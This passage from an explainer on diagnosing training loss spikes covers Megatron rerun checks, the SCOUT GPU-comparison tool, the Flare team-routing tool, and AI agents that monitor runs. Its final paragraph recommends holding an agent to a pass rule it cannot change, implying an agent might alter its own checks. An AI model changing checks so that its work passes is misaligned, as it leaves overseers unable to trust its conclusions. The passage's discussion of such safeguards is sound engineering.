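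NVIDIA labels the rerun feature in Megatron Bridge experimental, and the example settings turn on the NaN check but turn off the check for spiking losses. A team that copies these settings would get no rerun when the loss spikes but stays finite. AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* recommends keeping the NaN check on and considering the checks for spikes and large gradients when a configuration is unstable.

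Megatron-LM also has a helper function that can use the results to list a step for skipping if a rank records an abnormal value more than once at that step. Skipping these steps keeps the job going, but steps affected by a bad batch, a bug or an input-dependent chip defect would all end up on the same list.

### SCOUT's comparisons between GPUs

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source tool that compares GPUs throughout the run instead of waiting for an alarm. It works with Megatron Core, DeepSpeed and other PyTorch software. It uses the model replicas that data parallelism already creates, because corresponding ranks in different replicas should get the same result from the same input.

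Between training steps, SCOUT sends one rank's input and random state to the corresponding ranks, which each repeat the forward and backward pass of one layer. They then exchange 64-bit fingerprints of the outputs and gradients, and if more than half agree, SCOUT reports the ranks that differ. It can also repeat the optimizer's update on a copied slice of the parameters. The replay doesn't change the training state.

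A group needs at least three ranks for this, because if there are only two and they disagree, you can't tell which is wrong. Large runs usually have enough. The trillion-parameter Megatron configuration on 3,072 GPUs had six replicas, and Llama 3 405B had 128.

Wang estimates the cost as

```
overhead ≈ V / (I · N)
```

where V is the number of input variants, I is the number of training steps between checks, and N is the number of layers. With three variants, a check every 20 steps and 50 layers, the estimate is 0.3 percent. Wang has not measured the effect on training speed, and infrequent checks can miss short-lived errors.

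In tests on up to 16 GPUs, SCOUT located the faulty rank in all 344 trials with small numerical errors and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. Software injected all the errors, and they were present during SCOUT's replay. A real defect may appear only occasionally, and Wang states that SCOUT does not cover a fault that occurs only once. SCOUT also switches PyTorch to deterministic mode only for the replay, so it could miss a race condition in a faster kernel.

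SCOUT also labels the checkpoints that are safe to return to, which helps when the state was damaged before the replay begins. In mixture-of-experts models, the number of tokens that reach an expert varies, and some defects may appear only at certain input sizes. Testing every size would take too long, so SCOUT picks a small set that uses the same paths through the GPU code. In one test, 16 sizes stood in for 3,457. SCOUT counts a checkpoint as verified only after testing the whole set twice without finding an error, which takes 640 steps with 16 sizes and a check every 20 steps.

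If SCOUT reports one rank shortly before a spike, faulty hardware is the first cause to suspect, though a bug that affects only that rank would produce the same report. If all ranks agree, the cause could still be a bug in the shared code or an unstable optimizer.

### Teams that own different layers

The evidence needed to diagnose a spike is often spread across several teams. At Ant Group, according to Cui and colleagues, algorithm teams adapt models and write the training scripts, an infrastructure team maintains the frameworks and fast kernels, and an operations team runs the GPUs, the network and the operating system. Under that arrangement, an algorithm team would be responsible for the optimizer settings behind a spike, the infrastructure team for a Megatron bug and the operations team for a defective chip.

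Even problems with a simple fix can involve more than one team. Algorithm teams sometimes add unnecessary synchronization, which slows the job by making the program wait for the GPU. The fix is usually to remove a few lines from the training script, but the algorithm team often needs the infrastructure team's help to find them. A loss spike is harder to assign because its shape doesn't show which team should investigate first.

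Flare, a tool built by Cui and colleagues, sends each problem to the team most likely to solve it, with errors and sudden slowdowns going to operations and persistent slowdowns going to the algorithm or infrastructure team. In three months on a cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs, they counted 127 errors and 135 slowdowns in 3,047 jobs. Flare added only 0.43 percent to the running time on 1,024 GPUs. But it records timings and call stacks, and has no category for jobs that run at full speed and compute the wrong numbers. To route spikes the same way, a team would also need to record the values the job computes.

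ByteDance described an earlier system, MegaScale, in 2024, after training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. According to Cui and colleagues, MegaScale traced and visualized the training process, but engineers from several teams still had to find the cause by hand. It also required changes to the framework's own code, which made it hard to use with other frameworks. Flare attaches to the job from outside, so teams that use Megatron, DeepSpeed or PyTorch's own tools can share it.

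### AI agents that monitor training runs

Companies now give some of this work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the use of agents in its own research, estimates that agents monitoring training runs succeeded without human intervention 79 percent of the time. The estimate covers August 1 to October 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes the task as monitoring runs for problems. The success rate for writing the code that runs and serves finished models was 25 percent.

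Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, gives a fuller definition of the task. Under "monitoring runs", it includes watching training, reinforcement-learning and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge, and getting the run back on a healthy course. OpenAI used this classification to sort its agents' work in an earlier report with the same main title, from September, and probably did so again in November.

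An agent can meet that definition without finding the cause of a spike, for example if it returns to an earlier checkpoint and the loss recovers. The task also covers many problems that are easier than a loss spike, such as a crashed evaluation job. In September, OpenAI used another AI agent to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If it did the same in November, the 79 percent figure may leave out spikes that nobody could explain. The figure is good evidence that agents can watch over runs, but it does not show how often they can explain a spike.

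Much of the replay procedure would suit an agent, since it consists of repeating runs, comparing numbers and keeping records. Noticing when a replay has changed more than one thing is harder. Zephon's developers write that agents are good at running many experiments in parallel but less good at noticing that a result depends on something else, such as the number of GPUs, and that people are not good at this either. An agent replaying a spike should therefore have to reproduce the healthy steps, under a pass rule it cannot change, before it draws any conclusion.
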